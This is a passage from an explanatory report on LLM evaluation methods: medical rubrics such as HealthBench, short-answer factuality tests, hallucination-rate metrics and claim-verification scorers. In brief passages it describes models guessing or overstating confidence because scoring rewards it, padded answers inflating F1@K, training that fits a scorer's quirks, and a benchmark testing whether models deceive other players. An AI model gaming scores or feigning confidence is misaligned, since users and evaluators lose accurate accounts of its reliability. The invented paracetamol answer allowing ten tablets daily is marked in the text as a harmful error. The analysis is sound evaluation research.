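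Each condition carries between −10 and +10 points. Positive points reward something the answer should do, while negative ones penalise a fault. (HealthBench's own word for these conditions is "criteria".) A judge model receives the conversation, the answer and a single condition, and decides whether the answer meets it. It then does the same for the next condition. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* names GPT-4.1 as the original judge. The score for one answer is:

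score = points for all conditions met ÷ sum of all positive points

The denominator leaves out negative points, so a perfect answer scores 1 and a harmful one can score below 0. Here is an invented rubric in the style of HealthBench, applied to the faulty paracetamol answer:

| Condition | Points | Axis | Met? | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits her to six tablets in 24 hours | +10 | Context awareness | No | 0 |
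| Warns about other medicines with paracetamol | +7 | Completeness | No | 0 |
| Gives one or two tablets as a single dose | +5 | Completeness | No | 0 |
| Gives a gap of at least four hours | +5 | Completeness | Yes | +5 |
| Allows more than eight tablets in 24 hours | −10 | Accuracy | Yes | −10 |
| Puts paracetamol in the wrong drug class | −2 | Accuracy | Yes | −2 |

The answer earns −7 points out of a possible 27, a score of −0.26. If the model had only told the user to ask her pharmacist, it would have scored 0. The single sentence "Take no more than six tablets in 24 hours" would score 10/27, or 0.37.

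Implementations differ in how they handle scores below zero. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a version of OpenAI's test in a public library of evaluations, leaves them negative and forces only the final average into the range from 0 to 1. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a formula that raises each negative score to 0 before averaging. Suppose a model gives one user the faulty answer and another the single correct sentence. Its average is 0.06 by the first method and 0.19 by the second. The second method also gives a dangerous answer the same score as a harmless refusal, which seems bad for a medical test.

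A case from Ravichandran and colleagues, who were testing their own company's medical assistant, shows how penalties work. A clinician wrote that a patient with haemophilia was still bleeding into a joint and losing blood pressure. The assistant earned 7 points for recommending fluids but missed 8 because it gave no specific dose for the clotting factor. It also never said to call for help, so it missed the 10 points for doing so within the first two sentences, and a separate condition subtracted 10 for not doing so at all. The total is −3 out of 25, or −0.12. Omitting the call for help therefore lowers the score by 20 points, compared with 10 for mentioning it too late.

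HealthBench assigns every condition to one of five axes, and evaluators can compute a separate score for each axis. According to Inspect Evals, 39% of the conditions concern completeness, 33% accuracy, 16% context awareness, 8% communication quality and 4% instruction following. Context awareness and instruction following together correspond roughly to contextual alignment. No axis covers reasoning consistency, so an answer that contradicts itself loses points for the contradiction only if it triggers one of the listed conditions, as the conversion of 4 g into ten tablets does in the invented rubric.

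### Current results and the effect of length

Scores on OpenAI's 2025 chart ranged widely, from 32.0% for GPT-4o to 59.8% for o3 and 67.2% for the reasoning version of GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026, corrected later that month) compares five recent models, whose HealthBench scores fall in a much narrower range, between 55.8 and 58.3 out of 100 after an adjustment for length. On HealthBench Consensus, which includes only conditions that several physicians agreed on, all five score between 95.1 and 95.6.

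OpenAI believes HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling" for the leading models, meaning that little of the remaining difference between their scores reflects real quality. It recommends HealthBench Professional, a newer test of tasks that clinicians bring to a model. The same five models are further apart on this test, from 51.8 for GPT-5.5 to 64.7 for GPT-6 Astra. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that OpenAI released the test together with a free chatbot for medical professionals.

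The length adjustment corrects for rubrics' tendency to favour longer answers, which have more chances to meet a positive condition even if readers don't want the extra length. OpenAI treats 2,000 characters as the neutral length. For every 500 characters above it, OpenAI subtracts 2.99 points on HealthBench or 1.47 on HealthBench Professional, and it adds the same amount for every 500 below. GPT-5.5's answers on HealthBench Professional averaged 3,818 characters, so the adjustment lowered its score from 57.2 to 51.8.

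On HealthBench itself, this adjustment reverses the order of two models. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 58.7 before it and GPT-6 Astra 56.9, but Terra's answers were about 30% longer. After the adjustment, Astra leads by 58.3 to 57.0. Length may also help explain why GPT-5 scored about ten points more in 2025 than Astra's unadjusted score in 2026, so that gap is weak evidence that OpenAI's models have become worse at medicine.

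The same problem affects the comparison with doctors. Physicians who wrote answers without AI scored only 13%, according to Inspect Evals. A likely reason is that a busy doctor writes only a few sentences, which cannot meet ten conditions. The score is poor evidence that a patient would be worse off with the doctor's reply.

Scores from different judges are not interchangeable either. With the cheaper GPT-4o mini as judge, Inspect Evals measured 50.5% for o3 on a sample of 250 conversations, while OpenAI had published 60%. The standard error was about 2 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

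### Choosing the conditions

Yes-or-no conditions are more practical than ratings in one respect: people can dispute them one at a time. A developer who thinks a score is unfair can find the condition that the judge got wrong, but a rating of 3 out of 5 gives her little to check. However, a condition doesn't allow partial credit. An answer that tells the paracetamol user to "be careful with other painkillers" half meets the condition about other medicines, and the judge has to mark it as met or unmet. Qualities such as clarity are also hard to break into conditions, and a rating scale with a description of each point may suit them better.

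Adding up points can hide a serious fault. Suppose an answer meets all four positive conditions in the invented rubric but also says that ten tablets a day is fine. It would score 17/27, or 0.63, well above the 0.37 given to the safe one-sentence answer. Evaluators can prevent this by making some conditions compulsory, so that an answer fails if it breaks any of them. They should at least report how often models incur the most serious penalties.

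Evaluators also have to choose between one general rubric and a separate one for each prompt. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each. A general rubric might require the answer to "include all relevant clinical facts", while a rubric for one prompt might require "guidance on acetaminophen dosage for the user's weight of 50kg". To apply the general rubric, the judge has to know what the relevant facts are, and if it shares a gap in knowledge with the model it is grading, it won't catch the omission. The prompt-specific rubric supplies those facts, but an expert has to write a new one for every prompt.

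A program can check some conditions without a judge. *Fig* (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, 2026) tests whether models deceive, betray or cooperate with other players in text games. It combines a judge model's yes-or-no verdicts with programmed checks of the game state, such as the rewards each player received. If a programmed check finds the behaviour, that result is final. If it finds nothing, the judge's verdict stands, because a program can recognise only the forms of a behaviour that somebody anticipated. The same method would work for the paracetamol prompt, with a program looking for a few dangerous phrases and the judge assessing the rest.

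### Rubrics written by models

Experts are the expensive part of writing rubrics, so several groups have tried using models instead. *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026) gives a model medical evidence on the question and detailed instructions for turning it into conditions. If the evidence lists particular drugs, doses or symptoms, the rubric has to name them. Every warning sign and reason not to take a drug has to become a high-stakes condition. Conditions critical to safety or accuracy carry 8 to 10 points, positive or negative. Those on completeness and context carry 4 to 7, and those on minor details or style carry 1 to 3.

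This makes the weights consistent across thousands of rubrics, but it fixes a judgment about what matters. The warning about other medicines that contain paracetamol concerns both completeness and safety, so its weight depends on how the model that writes the rubric classifies it.

The rubrics in Hu and colleagues' group-chat test rely less on a language model. Some conditions come directly from the facts the reply should respect. A trip reminder, for example, has to count all nine travellers. Fixed rules add the penalties, which are based on complaints from real users. One penalty is for giving a departure date that the group has since changed. A language model proposes only the remaining conditions, which cover how well the reply does the task. Three annotators reviewed 60 of these rubrics, and a majority found 90% of them sound, relevant and complete.

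Reviewers may approve a rubric without noticing that it lacks something an expert would have included. Skalnes and colleagues had three models write rubrics for 105 HealthBench questions and compared them with the physicians' rubrics, ignoring point values. Earlier methods of comparison gave unclear results. When a judge model looked for conditions with similar meanings in the two rubrics, agreement was about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it dropped as low as 0.1 when the researchers told the judge to match more strictly.

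They therefore tested the rubrics by editing answers. GPT-5.6 Terra first answered each question, then changed its answer as little as possible to meet every condition in the model-written rubric. A judge scored both versions with the physicians' rubric. The measure is the net increase in the physicians' conditions met, divided by the number the original answer failed. If the original failed four conditions and the edited version fails three, the result is 25%. The researchers also tested edits that made answers fail every condition, and repeated both tests with the physicians' rubric as the target.

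Making answers worse by one rubric also made them substantially worse by the other, but improving them by one rubric had little effect on the other score. Answers that Terra edited to satisfy rubrics from Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, did not improve by the physicians' standard. Answers edited to satisfy rubrics from Anthropic's Opus 5, a much more capable model, improved by a small but statistically significant amount.

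One explanation is that almost any reasonable rubric will fail a bad answer, but there are many ways for an answer to be good. Consistent with this, answers edited to satisfy the physicians did not reliably score higher on the model-written rubrics either. Part of the gap may therefore come from choices that two physicians would also make differently, but the study did not compare physicians with one another. It also covers only one answering model and one subject.

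For now, a model-written rubric looks useful for detecting when a model has become worse, for instance after an update to a medical assistant. But training a model to score well on such a rubric may bring few improvements that a physician would value.

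## Factual accuracy in short answers

Factual accuracy is easiest to score when a question has one short answer, such as a name or a date, because the scorer needs only a single reference answer instead of a rubric. Evaluators still have to decide how to count questions a model declines to answer, and that choice can reverse a ranking, as it did for o3 and GPT-5.

### Correct, incorrect or not attempted

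Several current tests take their grading from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions from OpenAI. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) use a judge model to compare each answer with a reference answer and grade it correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The reference answer is Wout Weghorst, and a correct answer must name him and not contradict that. "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" is incorrect, and so is an answer that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too. "I don't know" counts as not attempted, as does advice to look it up online.

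These grades are simple enough for a judge model to apply well. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers and disagreed with the judge on two. But the judge checks only whether an answer agrees with the reference answer, so a model that names Weghorst and then invents the minute of his goal can still pass.

Tests also differ in how they separate incorrect answers from those not attempted. *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024) keeps the original definitions, under which an incomplete answer with no contradiction is not attempted. The judge in *Cortex* (2026) is told to mark incomplete answers as incorrect and answers too vague to make a factual claim as not attempted. A model that often gives incomplete answers would therefore appear to make more mistakes in *Cortex*.

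### Faulty questions and wrong answer keys

OpenAI's trainers wrote the SimpleQA questions and kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong. A second trainer then answered each question independently, and OpenAI dropped any question on which the two disagreed. A third trainer answered 1,000 of the remaining questions, and from the mismatches Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the set was faulty. One faulty question concerned when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve, a date on which reputable sources disagree. Another had two correct answers because the same fair exhibited John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce in both 2014 and 2015.

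In *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google found further problems with SimpleQA. It contained 119 questions about when various Colombian municipalities were founded, and about a third of its questions asked for a date. Many questions also came from the same web pages. The team removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics and types of answer, and checked the remaining reference answers against several sources. They also dropped 809 questions because the websites behind them restrict how AI companies may use their content. The final set has 1,000 questions.

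The team compared sources for the last 1,218 candidate questions and removed 145 (12%) as ambiguous or disputed, four times the rate estimated earlier for the full set. One likely reason is that they had already favoured questions that three models all got wrong, and a question can look hard because its answer key is wrong.

SimpleQA Verified also accepts some numerical answers that differ slightly from the reference. The reference answer for how many UN Volunteers served in 2019 is 8,282, and the original instructions led the judge to reject 8,333. The new key accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Small counts still have to be exact, while very large figures can be off by about 5%. Haas and colleagues also now grade a response as "not attempted" if it lists several candidates without choosing one, even if the right answer is among them.

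On average, models scored about the same on both sets, since removing faulty questions made the test easier and choosing hard ones made it harder. But GPT-4o and two Claude models scored 3.5 to 4.4 points lower on the new set. GPT-4o and an earlier Claude model were two of the three models the team used to find hard questions, which may explain some of the drop. The third was an earlier Gemini model, though, and the newer Gemini models' scores barely changed.

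### How declined questions change a ranking

Suppose two models each receive 100 questions. Model A gets 60 right and 35 wrong, and declines 5. Model B gets 45 right and 5 wrong, and declines 50.

| Measure | Calculation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right ÷ all questions | 60% | 45% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | right ÷ (right + wrong) | 63% | 90% |
| Right minus wrong | right − wrong | 25 | 40 |
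| Share of questions not answered correctly that were answered wrongly | wrong ÷ (wrong + declined) | 87.5% | 9% |

Model A scores higher than model B on accuracy but lower on the other three measures. It is the better choice for someone who will check every answer, such as a quiz writer looking for leads. For questions about medicine doses, most people would prefer model B.

Claude Opus 4 attempted only 35.5% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified. It ranked ninth of 13 models on accuracy over all questions, with 19.2%, but second on accuracy over the ones it attempted, with 54.1%. A model could score 100% on the second measure by answering one question correctly and declining the rest. The second measure also compares models on different sets of questions, because models decline different ones.

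SimpleQA combines the two kinds of accuracy into an F-score, using the same formula as token F1. Model A gets 61.5 and model B gets 60, although they behave very differently. The F-score also encourages guessing. It equals twice the number of right answers divided by the total number of questions plus the number attempted, so one more guess helps on average if its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. Model B would gain by answering any question it had more than a 30% chance of getting right. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this type of problem and suggest subtracting a fixed penalty for each wrong answer instead.

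### Does right-or-wrong grading teach models to guess?

The researcher who pointed out the F-score's weakness, Adam Kalai, later made a broader argument about grading. According to Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, models make up plausible falsehoods partly because most tests reward them for guessing. ("Hallucination" is the usual name for such a falsehood.)

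A model cannot work out a stranger's birthday from other facts, so it has to learn it from its training text. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" instead. But if a right answer scores 1 point and anything else scores 0, the model never does better by declining, because even a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

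Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gives partial credit. Developers who train their models to do well on such tests will therefore tend to produce models that guess. The researchers think adding a few specialised hallucination tests would do little to change this as long as the best-known leaderboards still reward guessing.

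They propose telling the model in the prompt how confident it should be before it answers. If the target is *t*, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points. A model with a probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*, so answering pays only when the model is more confident than the target. A target of 50% means a penalty of 1 point, and a target of 90% means 9 points. (For 75%, the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

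The models in the table tie at 42.5 when a wrong answer loses half a point, the penalty for a target of one third. Model A scores higher with smaller penalties and model B with larger ones. At 9 points, A scores −255 and B scores 0. Real models might answer differently if the prompt included the penalty, which is why Kalai and colleagues want it there. A model that adjusted well to the penalty could then score highest at every target.

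The proposal depends on models having some idea of how likely they are to be right. Wei and colleagues asked models from 2024 to give their confidence in each answer as a percentage. Answers given with higher confidence were more often correct, but the models consistently overstated their confidence.

More recent experiments support part of the argument. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes training a small open model, Qwen3-8B, with a reward for either answering correctly or admitting uncertainty. On one set of factual questions, the model rarely declined to answer before training. Afterwards it declined 55.2% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Overall accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms, so the model mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer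 In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for saying "I don't know" can also reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

These experiments changed the reward in training rather than the scoring on leaderboards. They show that a model can learn to decline sensibly, but they don't test whether developers would train their models differently if leaderboards changed. Benchmarks also may not be the main cause of guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the argument about guessing but also attributes guessing to training on human feedback, which can reward confident answers whether or not they are correct. If so, new scoring rules would remove only some of the pressure to guess.

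Kalai and colleagues concede that three grades are also too few, since a date that is off by one day gets the same grade as a fatal dose. Evaluators can set larger penalties for prompts where a mistake would do more harm.

### AA-Omniscience and its "hallucination rate"

AA-Omniscience, a test from the company Artificial Analysis, subtracts points for wrong answers in its main score. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. GPT-5 also revised or removed ambiguous questions. For example, it added the name of the court and the year to a question about which case dealt with a point of contract law. Models answer without web search or other tools, and the prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The prompt does not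 state the size of the penalty, though Kalai and colleagues would want it to.

The test has a fourth grade, "partially correct", for answers that are accurate but not detailed enough. If the reference answer is 24.8, then 25 is partially correct and 28.0 is incorrect. Two of the test's measures are:

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

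Without partially correct answers, these are the last two rows of the table above. Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), omits partially correct answers from its short description of the rate, but the paper and the current results page include them.

The hallucination rate covers only the questions the model did not answer correctly, so it is not a share of all answers. News reports sometimes miss this. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, writes that Google's model hallucinates "4.2% of the time". The share of all answers that are wrong is the hallucination rate multiplied by the share of questions the model did not answer correctly. Voss also reports that the model was right on at least 45% of questions, so at most about 2.3% of its answers were wrong.

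Writers can also attribute a rate to the wrong test. In a chapter summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives hallucination rates of 22% to 94% for 26 models without saying what they are percentages of. The next sentence gives results from a different test, on whether models can tell knowledge from belief. A United Nations University page presents the 22% to 94% as results of that second test.

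The hallucination rate can be misleading for a knowledgeable model such as Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current results page, lists it first on both accuracy (79%) and net score (67). The difference between these figures means that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate is about 57% (12 ÷ 21) because the rate is calculated only over the 21% of questions it did not answer correctly. A reader who mistook 57% for the share of all answers that were wrong would think the model was wrong more often than right.

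Two versions of Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, comes third with 8%. A model needs little knowledge to do well on this measure, because it can decline whenever it is unsure. The rate can also get worse as a model learns. If model B learned the answers to 40 of the 50 questions it had declined, it would still give 5 wrong answers, but its hallucination rate would rise from 9% to 33%.

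The net score avoids this problem, since every new right answer raises it. At launch, however, a model that declined every question would have come fourth, because only three of the 36 models scored above zero. The best of them, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored only 4.8. Scores are now far higher, even though version 1.1 dropped the questions that had become too easy.

At this level, mistakes in the answer key start to matter. If 3% of the reference answers were wrong, as Wei and colleagues estimated for SimpleQA, they could account for a quarter of the answers that count against Fable 5.2. Leaked questions appear to matter less, since the average difference in net score between published and private questions was only 0.2 points across 86 models.

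Artificial Analysis has also done some of what Kalai and colleagues asked of leaderboards. Its general ranking of models includes AA-Omniscience, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy 10% of the total weight and the hallucination rate 5%. A correct guess still raises a model's score in this ranking, but a wrong guess now lowers it.

### Answering from memory and looking things up

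A model with web search can answer many questions that it could not answer from memory. Haas and colleagues found that models score almost perfectly on SimpleQA Verified when they can use tools, so the benchmark is useful only for testing memory. Google's FACTS benchmarks therefore test memory and search separately.

FACTS Parametric tests how well a model can answer questions from its parameters, the numbers it learns in training. Cheng and colleagues started with questions that interest many users and kept those with an answer in Wikipedia, which most models have probably seen in training. They then removed every question that any of five open models could answer from memory. Three people checked each remaining question, and the final set has 2,104.

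FACTS Search has 1,884 questions that are hard to answer without looking something up. Many take several steps, such as finding the birth years of three Olympic boxers and adding them. Every model uses the same search engine, so none has the advantage of a better one.

The two tests rank models quite differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro came second of 15 models when answering from memory (63.2%) but thirteenth when using search (63.9%). GPT-5 mini answered 16.0% of questions correctly from memory and declined to answer 67.6%. With search, it answered 67.9% correctly and declined 22.5%. These models date from 2025, and the two tests use different questions, so the gap between the scores does not measure exactly how much search helps. An evaluator choosing a model for a product with web search would still have learned little from the memory test.

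A wrong answer from memory does not prove that the model lacks the fact. Dickson (2026), in *GPT-5, Gemini-3 recall lost facts via reasoning*, reports on a study by Google Research and the Technion, which found that these models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts tested but could not recall about a third of them without extra reasoning. When the models reasoned for longer, they recovered up to 65% of the facts they had missed. Evaluators should therefore report how much reasoning they allowed, since it may change how much a model appears to know.

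### Facts that change

A reference answer can also become wrong after the evaluators write it. The makers of these tests mostly avoid this by choosing facts that stay the same. For instance, SimpleQA's writers had to specify the season when asking about a television character's partner, because the partner might change in a later one. For FACTS Search, three people had to agree that the answer was unlikely to change within five years.

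Testing only stable facts keeps the answer keys valid for longer, but it leaves out much of what people ask, such as who holds an office now or what the current advice on a medicine is. A model may confidently give last year's answer to such a question, and a test of stable facts won't detect the error. Evaluators who want to include these questions need to record the date and source of each reference answer and check it again before every run. For the paracetamol prompts, that means rereading the NHS pages. Recording outdated answers separately from invented ones also helps, because access to a current source may fix only the outdated ones.

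## Factual accuracy in long answers

No answer key can list everything a model might say in a 400-word answer about a medicine. Evaluators therefore usually break a long answer into atomic claims and check each one against evidence, a procedure called decompose-and-verify.

A language model first splits the answer into claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone, since nobody can check "This is 10 tablets" without the sentence before it. It also drops anything that evidence cannot settle, such as an opinion or "I hope this helps". A program then looks for evidence on each remaining claim, and a judge model labels the claim as supported or unsupported. The score is the answer's precision. Here is the procedure applied to the paracetamol answer:

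| Self-contained claim | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Adults can take up to 4 g of paracetamol in 24 hours | The NHS maximum is eight 500 mg tablets | Supported |
| 4 g of paracetamol is ten 500 mg tablets | 4 g ÷ 500 mg = 8 | Unsupported |
| Paracetamol is in the same drug class as ibuprofen | Ibuprofen is an NSAID, paracetamol an aniline derivative | Unsupported |
| Doses of paracetamol should be at least four hours apart | The NHS gives the same gap | Supported |

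Precision is again 0.5, but a small change in wording could raise it. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du et al., 2026) filters out imperative sentences along with opinions, because an instruction is neither true nor false. If the model had written "Take 10 tablets a day", such a filter would probably remove the most dangerous sentence in the answer, and the score would rise to 2/3. Evaluators of medical or legal advice need to turn instructions into checkable claims before filtering.

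### From FActScore to VeriScore

FActScore (2023) set the pattern for scoring factual accuracy in long answers. It splits biographies into short statements that each contain one piece of information, then calculates the share supported by a trusted source such as Wikipedia. Its way of extracting claims suits only biographies.

SAFE (2024) extended the method to other subjects and replaced the fixed source with web search. For each claim, a language model writes five search queries, reading the results of each before writing the next, and then judges the claim. SAFE also added steps to replace vague references, such as "he" or "the company", and to discard claims irrelevant to the prompt.

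VeriScore (2024) omits the relevance check, arguing that it also discarded many claims worth checking. It extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute. It reads the surrounding sentences during extraction, so it needs no separate rewriting step.

VeriScore's claims are also longer, because they keep details such as dates and places. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) illustrates the difficulty of choosing a claim's length with the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million excluding overseas departments." Splitting it into the smallest possible pieces gives "France has a population of 64.5 million", which omits the date and the exclusion. VeriScore keeps the sentence whole, so a wrong year makes the entire claim unsupported even if the population figure is right.

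TriQua stores the population as the core of the claim and attaches the date and the exclusion as separate qualifiers. It scores each part, so an answer with only the year wrong gets 2/3 for this sentence instead of 0. On 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, TriQua's scores differed from human scores by about 8 percentage points on average, and VeriScore's by about 9. The gain is small, but a developer may find it more useful to learn that the year was wrong.

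Splitting can also change what a sentence means. Wang and colleagues avoid some of these changes by checking most sentences whole. Their program draws a graph of the people, places and other things that a sentence connects. If the chain of connections is long, or the graph has separate parts, the program checks each connection individually and searches again for those it could not settle.

### Faster verifiers

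Checking claims separately is slow, and ten claims about one person may produce ten searches that return the same pages. Two newer systems, FIRE and VeriFastScore, reduce this work. FIRE stops searching as soon as it can reach a verdict on a claim, while VeriFastScore searches once per sentence and uses a model trained to extract and label all the claims together.

In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to manage the whole process. It groups claims about the same subject and labels a group directly if it is confident about all its claims. Otherwise it searches, writes a short note on what it found and uses the note for the rest of the group. The table compares the verifiers on FaStFact-Bench, a set of answers with human labels. Macro-F1 averages a verifier's scores for identifying supported and unsupported claims. The search counts also include searches on a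 second test set.

| Verifier | Searches per answer | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims it accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 35.9 | 64.6 | 47% |
| SAFE | 106.9 | 62.1 | 66% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 60.9 | 50% |
| FIRE | 37.7 | 69.3 | 48% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 65.0 | 36% |
| EAVer | 3.1 | 74.1 | 36% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older systems, because Zheng and colleagues scored only claims whose wording resembled a claim in the human list, and few of FActScore's claims did. Even so, a verifier that accepts a third or more of unsupported claims will make models look more accurate than they are.

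Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72.2 on the same test without searching, higher than every system in the table except EAVer. A capable judge model may therefore matter more than an elaborate search procedure. But a verifier that relies on its own memory can make the same factual mistake as the model it is checking, and EAVer has this weakness too whenever its confidence is high enough that it skips the search.

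### Recall at K and F1@K

Because one safe claim is enough for perfect precision, SAFE introduced a target number of supported claims, K, and a second measure that falls when an answer contains fewer. If S is the number of supported claims and T the number of all claims, the formulas are:

P = S ÷ T

recall at K = min(S ÷ K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × P × recall at K ÷ (P + recall at K)

Recall at K counts any supported claim, whether or not the user needs it, unlike recall against reference facts, which belongs to completeness. The next table scores three answers to the paracetamol question. The short answer contains only the true claim about the four-hour gap, and the padded answer is the faulty answer followed by ten true statements about the history of paracetamol.

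| Answer | S | T | P | F1@1 | F1@4 | F1@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 2 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Short | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Padded | 12 | 14 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The short answer scores higher than the faulty one when K is 1 and lower when K is 4. The padded answer scores 0.92 in every column, although it still gives ten tablets as the daily limit.

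F1@K encourages guessing, as SimpleQA's F-score does. While S is below K, the threshold is the same, so adding a claim raises the expected score if the claim's chance of being supported is more than half the current score. Once S reaches K, adding a claim helps only if that chance is higher than the share of claims supported so far.

Declining to answer lowers a model's score for the same reason. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary models with versions trained to abstain when they were likely to be wrong. On five sets of prompts for long answers, abstention lowered the average F1@K of Qwen3-8B from 65.6 to 30.2 and that of Llama-3.1-8B from 61.5 to 24.2. The scores don't show whether users were worse off, since an answer with no supported claims gets 0 even if the model declined to answer rather than inventing claims.

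Luo and colleagues had more success with a model that labels each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and leaves the unreliable material out of its answer. This raised Qwen3-8B's average to 70.6. But they used VeriScore both to create the training labels and to score the result, so part of the gain may come from fitting VeriScore's peculiarities.

### When the scoring matters more than the training

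Researchers have published several methods for training models to be more factual, and mostly chose their own tests to evaluate them. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five of these methods: FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH. They first repeated each experiment as originally described, then applied all five methods to one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and scored the results in the same way.

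None of the published results was fully replicated. FLAME improved the factual precision of biographies compared with standard training, but the claim that it did not reduce helpfulness was not supported. Judges preferred its answers to the standard model's in 37.7% of comparisons, against 51.2% in the original paper. The released version of FactAlign performed as reported, but a new training run made the model slightly worse.

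KnowRL's accuracy gain reproduced, but only because the measure excludes questions the model declines. On 500 SimpleQA questions, the released model scored 5.7%, up from 2.0% for the model it started from. It declined 93% of the questions, and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

In the shared comparison, Amatya and colleagues used VeriScore to score answers to about 490 requests for biographies and about 250 more general requests for information. The untrained model's precision was 35% on the biographies and 62% on the general requests. FAITH's model had started to answer in about one word. The other four methods still produced long answers, with precision between 28% and 34% on biographies and between 58% and 62% on general requests, and none was significantly better than the untrained model. No method improved significantly on SimpleQA or on TruthfulQA, a test of common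 misconceptions.

This is weak evidence that the methods cannot work. Amatya and colleagues trained each model only once, updated a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, and often trained for less time than the original teams. FactGRPO received about a tenth of its published number of training steps. The study gives stronger evidence about the scoring, because the researchers could change one part of the procedure and keep the answers the same:

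| Change in scoring | Effect on the same answers |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia article as evidence instead of web search | Precision on biographies falls by about 20 points for long answers |
| K of 29 instead of 5 | The untrained model's F1@K on biographies falls from 0.44 to 0.33 |
| Irrelevant claims removed | Precision of long answers falls by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on general requests |
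| Answers with no claims left out instead of scored as 0 | FAITH's precision on general requests rises from 10% to 78% |

The first two changes affected scores more than any of the four methods did. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. Changing the source of evidence also moved FLAME and FactGRPO from just below the untrained model to above it. Precision figures from FActScore with Wikipedia therefore cannot be compared with those from VeriScore with web search, even for the same prompts.

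K varied because evaluators often set it to the median number of claims per answer among the models they are comparing. When the comparison included five versions of FAITH, which gave one-word answers, the median for biographies dropped to 5 and every other model's F1@K went up. Amatya and colleagues fixed K at 20 for biographies. After they added a new run of FactGRPO, the median became 23, and with K set to 23 the only significant improvement in F1@K disappeared. Evaluators should choose K before they see the answers and report S and T alongside it.

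Repeating the procedure unchanged can also give different results. Two scoring runs produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers, because the model that extracts the claims can split the same text differently from one run to the next. Scoring the same answers several times would show how much the results vary for a given set of prompts.

The averaging method also affects the score. The untrained model's biographies contained 27.6 claims on average, of which 12.0 were supported. That is 43% of all claims, but the reported precision is 35% because the researchers calculated precision for each answer and then averaged the results. A two-sentence biography of an obscure person that is entirely wrong therefore counts as much as a well-known person's biography with fifty supported claims.

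### Checking VeriScore by hand

Two of the study's authors independently labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. They agreed that 24 were not claims. On the 203 claims they labelled the same way, VeriScore's verdict matched theirs 84% of the time, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.65. These claims were presumably the easier cases, since the two authors agreed on only 78% of claims, with a kappa of 0.50.

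VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. For many rejected claims, it had missed support in the search results, so its precision figures are probably too low. If the same error rates applied elsewhere, a measured precision of 35% would rise to about 57% after correction. This is a rough calculation from a small sample, but it suggests that readers should not take "unsupported" to mean "false". A true claim also counts as unsupported when the search finds nothing about it.

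This result seems to conflict with the table of verifiers, where VeriScore accepted half of the unsupported claims. However, the two tests used different answers, and the audit was narrower. Its annotators could judge a claim only from the search results, so they would mark it as supported even if the results backing it were wrong. Neither test shows that VeriScore errs in the same direction on every set of prompts, so evaluators need to check a sample from their own set.

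### Padding and one-word answers

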